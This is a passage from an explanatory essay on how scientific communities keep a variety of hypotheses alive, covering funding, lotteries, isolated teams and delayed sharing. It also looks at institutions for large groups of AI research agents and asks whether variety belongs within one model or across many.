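|---|---|---|
| Sharing fewer results | Slower learning, and possibly a lasting split | Suitable only for temporary independent checks |
| Stubbornness or mild confirmation bias | Camps that never agree, and less public trust | Too risky to encourage |
| Funding some less promising work | Researchers who do it may get little credit | Recommended, with compensation for the risk |
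| Lotteries among sound proposals | The first screening may favour some groups | Useful when experts disagree and accuracy matters more than speed |
| Ignoring some colleagues' findings | Injustice to them, and worse learning for those who ignore them | Promote the neglected work instead |
| Companies keeping results secret | Only the companies benefit from the delay | Require sharing, perhaps after a set period |

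They prefer funding because it can keep people testing different ideas without requiring anyone to hold an unreasonable belief. The approach is based on a standard strategy for choosing between uncertain options, in which a person usually picks the one that looks best and occasionally tries another. A field could do the same by having a few laboratories always work on less promising theories and report to the rest.

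Real communities can only approximate this. Scientists choose their own topics, and laboratories with specialised equipment can't easily switch to new ones. Experts may also disagree about which theories are promising. In medicine, the ethical rule of equipoise allows doctors to enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, so doctors can't test a treatment that nearly all of them think is worse.

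Isolating teams temporarily can still be useful as a check. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams used their own methods to produce images of a black hole separately before comparing them. Their agreement was stronger evidence because no team could copy another's mistake. Unlike Zollman's doctors, who test different treatments, these teams all worked on the same question.

How much variety a field needs depends on the problem. If one experiment can decide between two theories, the field needs little. But suppose drug B is worse than drug A on its own, yet far better when combined with a third drug that nobody has tried. A field that drops B after the first comparison will never find the combination. Wu and O'Connor point out that researchers on a new problem usually can't tell which of these situations they are in.

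### Institutions for AI researchers

Some of these difficulties disappear when the researchers are AI agents. Agents have no careers to risk and can switch topics at once, and a designer can decide what they work on. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) argues that large groups of agents will form some kind of organisation whether or not anyone designs it, so people should design it.

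In one system, lead agents compete for computing time by writing proposals. They include mavericks, who propose risky work; followers, who extend existing results; and skeptics, who propose replications and tests that might refute a claim. Skeptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Three judges score each proposal separately, on method, value and boldness. When the judges can see an agent's reputation, the system uses a lottery for proposals near the cutoff, so that early success does not decide who gets computing time later. Agents share their results at periodic conferences, which gives them time to test different approaches before they learn which is ahead.

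In the first trial, about 10,000 agents, including assistants working under lead agents, had a general instruction to improve how language models learn from text. The laboratories converged on one idea, building a large model from a smaller trained one. One laboratory found a small gain. Another then rebuilt the whole experiment and reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Others tested the claim and did not all agree, and the person in charge opened a new call for proposals to settle the question.

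The design thus preserved a disagreement about evidence even though the topic had narrowed. The person in charge contributed to that narrowing by basing each later call on the laboratories' earlier papers. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with unorganised agents or a central planner using the same computing power, so they can't say whether the institutions caused the useful disagreement. The boldness judge scored proposals an average of about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other judges did, either because bold proposals were scarce or because that judge was too harsh.

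Separate teams and assigned rivals look like the easiest remedies to transfer from people to agents, because a designer only has to write the rules and restrict access. Separation must cover shared files as well as messages. In one project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computing system, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results.

Whether delayed sharing helps depends more on the problem. Like withholding negative results, it may help when results are noisy, but it wastes effort when a failed test is conclusive.

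Using models from different developers is also easy, but it added only a little variety in Bisht and colleagues' study. Assigning each agent a different hypothesis should make their work differ more, much as a random start did in the grid game.

### What the variety costs

Delaying agreement can harm people outside the field, such as patients who receive the worse treatment while doctors keep testing it. Outsiders can also exploit the delay. Wu and O'Connor give the example of tobacco companies, which funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

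Most minority hypotheses are false, so testing them takes a lot of effort. If a field tests 50 hypotheses that each have an independent 2% chance of being true, it can expect one success on average, with a 36% chance of none. That may be worthwhile when tests are quick and a success is valuable, but few fields could run 50 ten-year drug trials with those odds. The agents in Station also spent effort on weak questions. Du and Chung asked an author of one of the original papers to rate 24 agent proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and 75% scored 1 or 2 out of 5. The rater may have preferred the paper's own line of research, but the main complaint was that the proposals focused on minor details.

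Some training methods make a model's answers more varied but less accurate, so variety scores alone are not enough to choose between models. In Li, Galhotra and Cardie's comparison, one method that rewards diversity raised the share of distinct equations in a small model's answers from 51% to 99%, but the model's average accuracy fell from 20.9% to 5.3%, making it one of the worst in the study.

### One varied model or many different ones

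Variety within each model matters mainly because people often consult only one. A researcher who asks a single model what might cause a disease doesn't benefit from the different answers other models would have given. A model that can weigh several explanations can also revise its answer in response to evidence, whereas a group of models that each stick to one explanation may keep giving conflicting answers whatever the evidence.

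But variety within a model can make its single best answer less accurate, as it did when Li and colleagues protected every training question. People who want a reliable answer to a routine question would lose accuracy without gaining anything. Spreading the variety across a population of models avoids this, because each model can be accurate in its own way. It also lets some agents commit to an unlikely idea for long enough to develop it.

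However, someone has to maintain a varied population of models. No developer gains much from selling the one model that favours unlikely hypotheses, even if science as a whole would benefit. The same problem leads individual scientists to explore too little, and it is a reason for funders or laboratories to assign someone to maintain the variety.

Whether variety is best placed within each model or across a group of agents also depends on its purpose. Each model needs to be able to name a rival hypothesis and give it a fair probability, because both happen within a single conversation. Testing hypotheses takes time and money, so it makes sense to divide the tests among many agents. A laboratory that runs copies of one model can ask it for ten hypotheses and assign one to each copy, but this works only if the model can produce a varied list.

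Assigning a different hypothesis to each of ten copies of a model doesn't make their judgements independent. If the model tends to dismiss a certain kind of evidence, all ten copies will probably dismiss it, including the one whose hypothesis it supports. Researchers who want a second opinion on an ambiguous result need a judge that makes different mistakes, and that judge may have to be a person.
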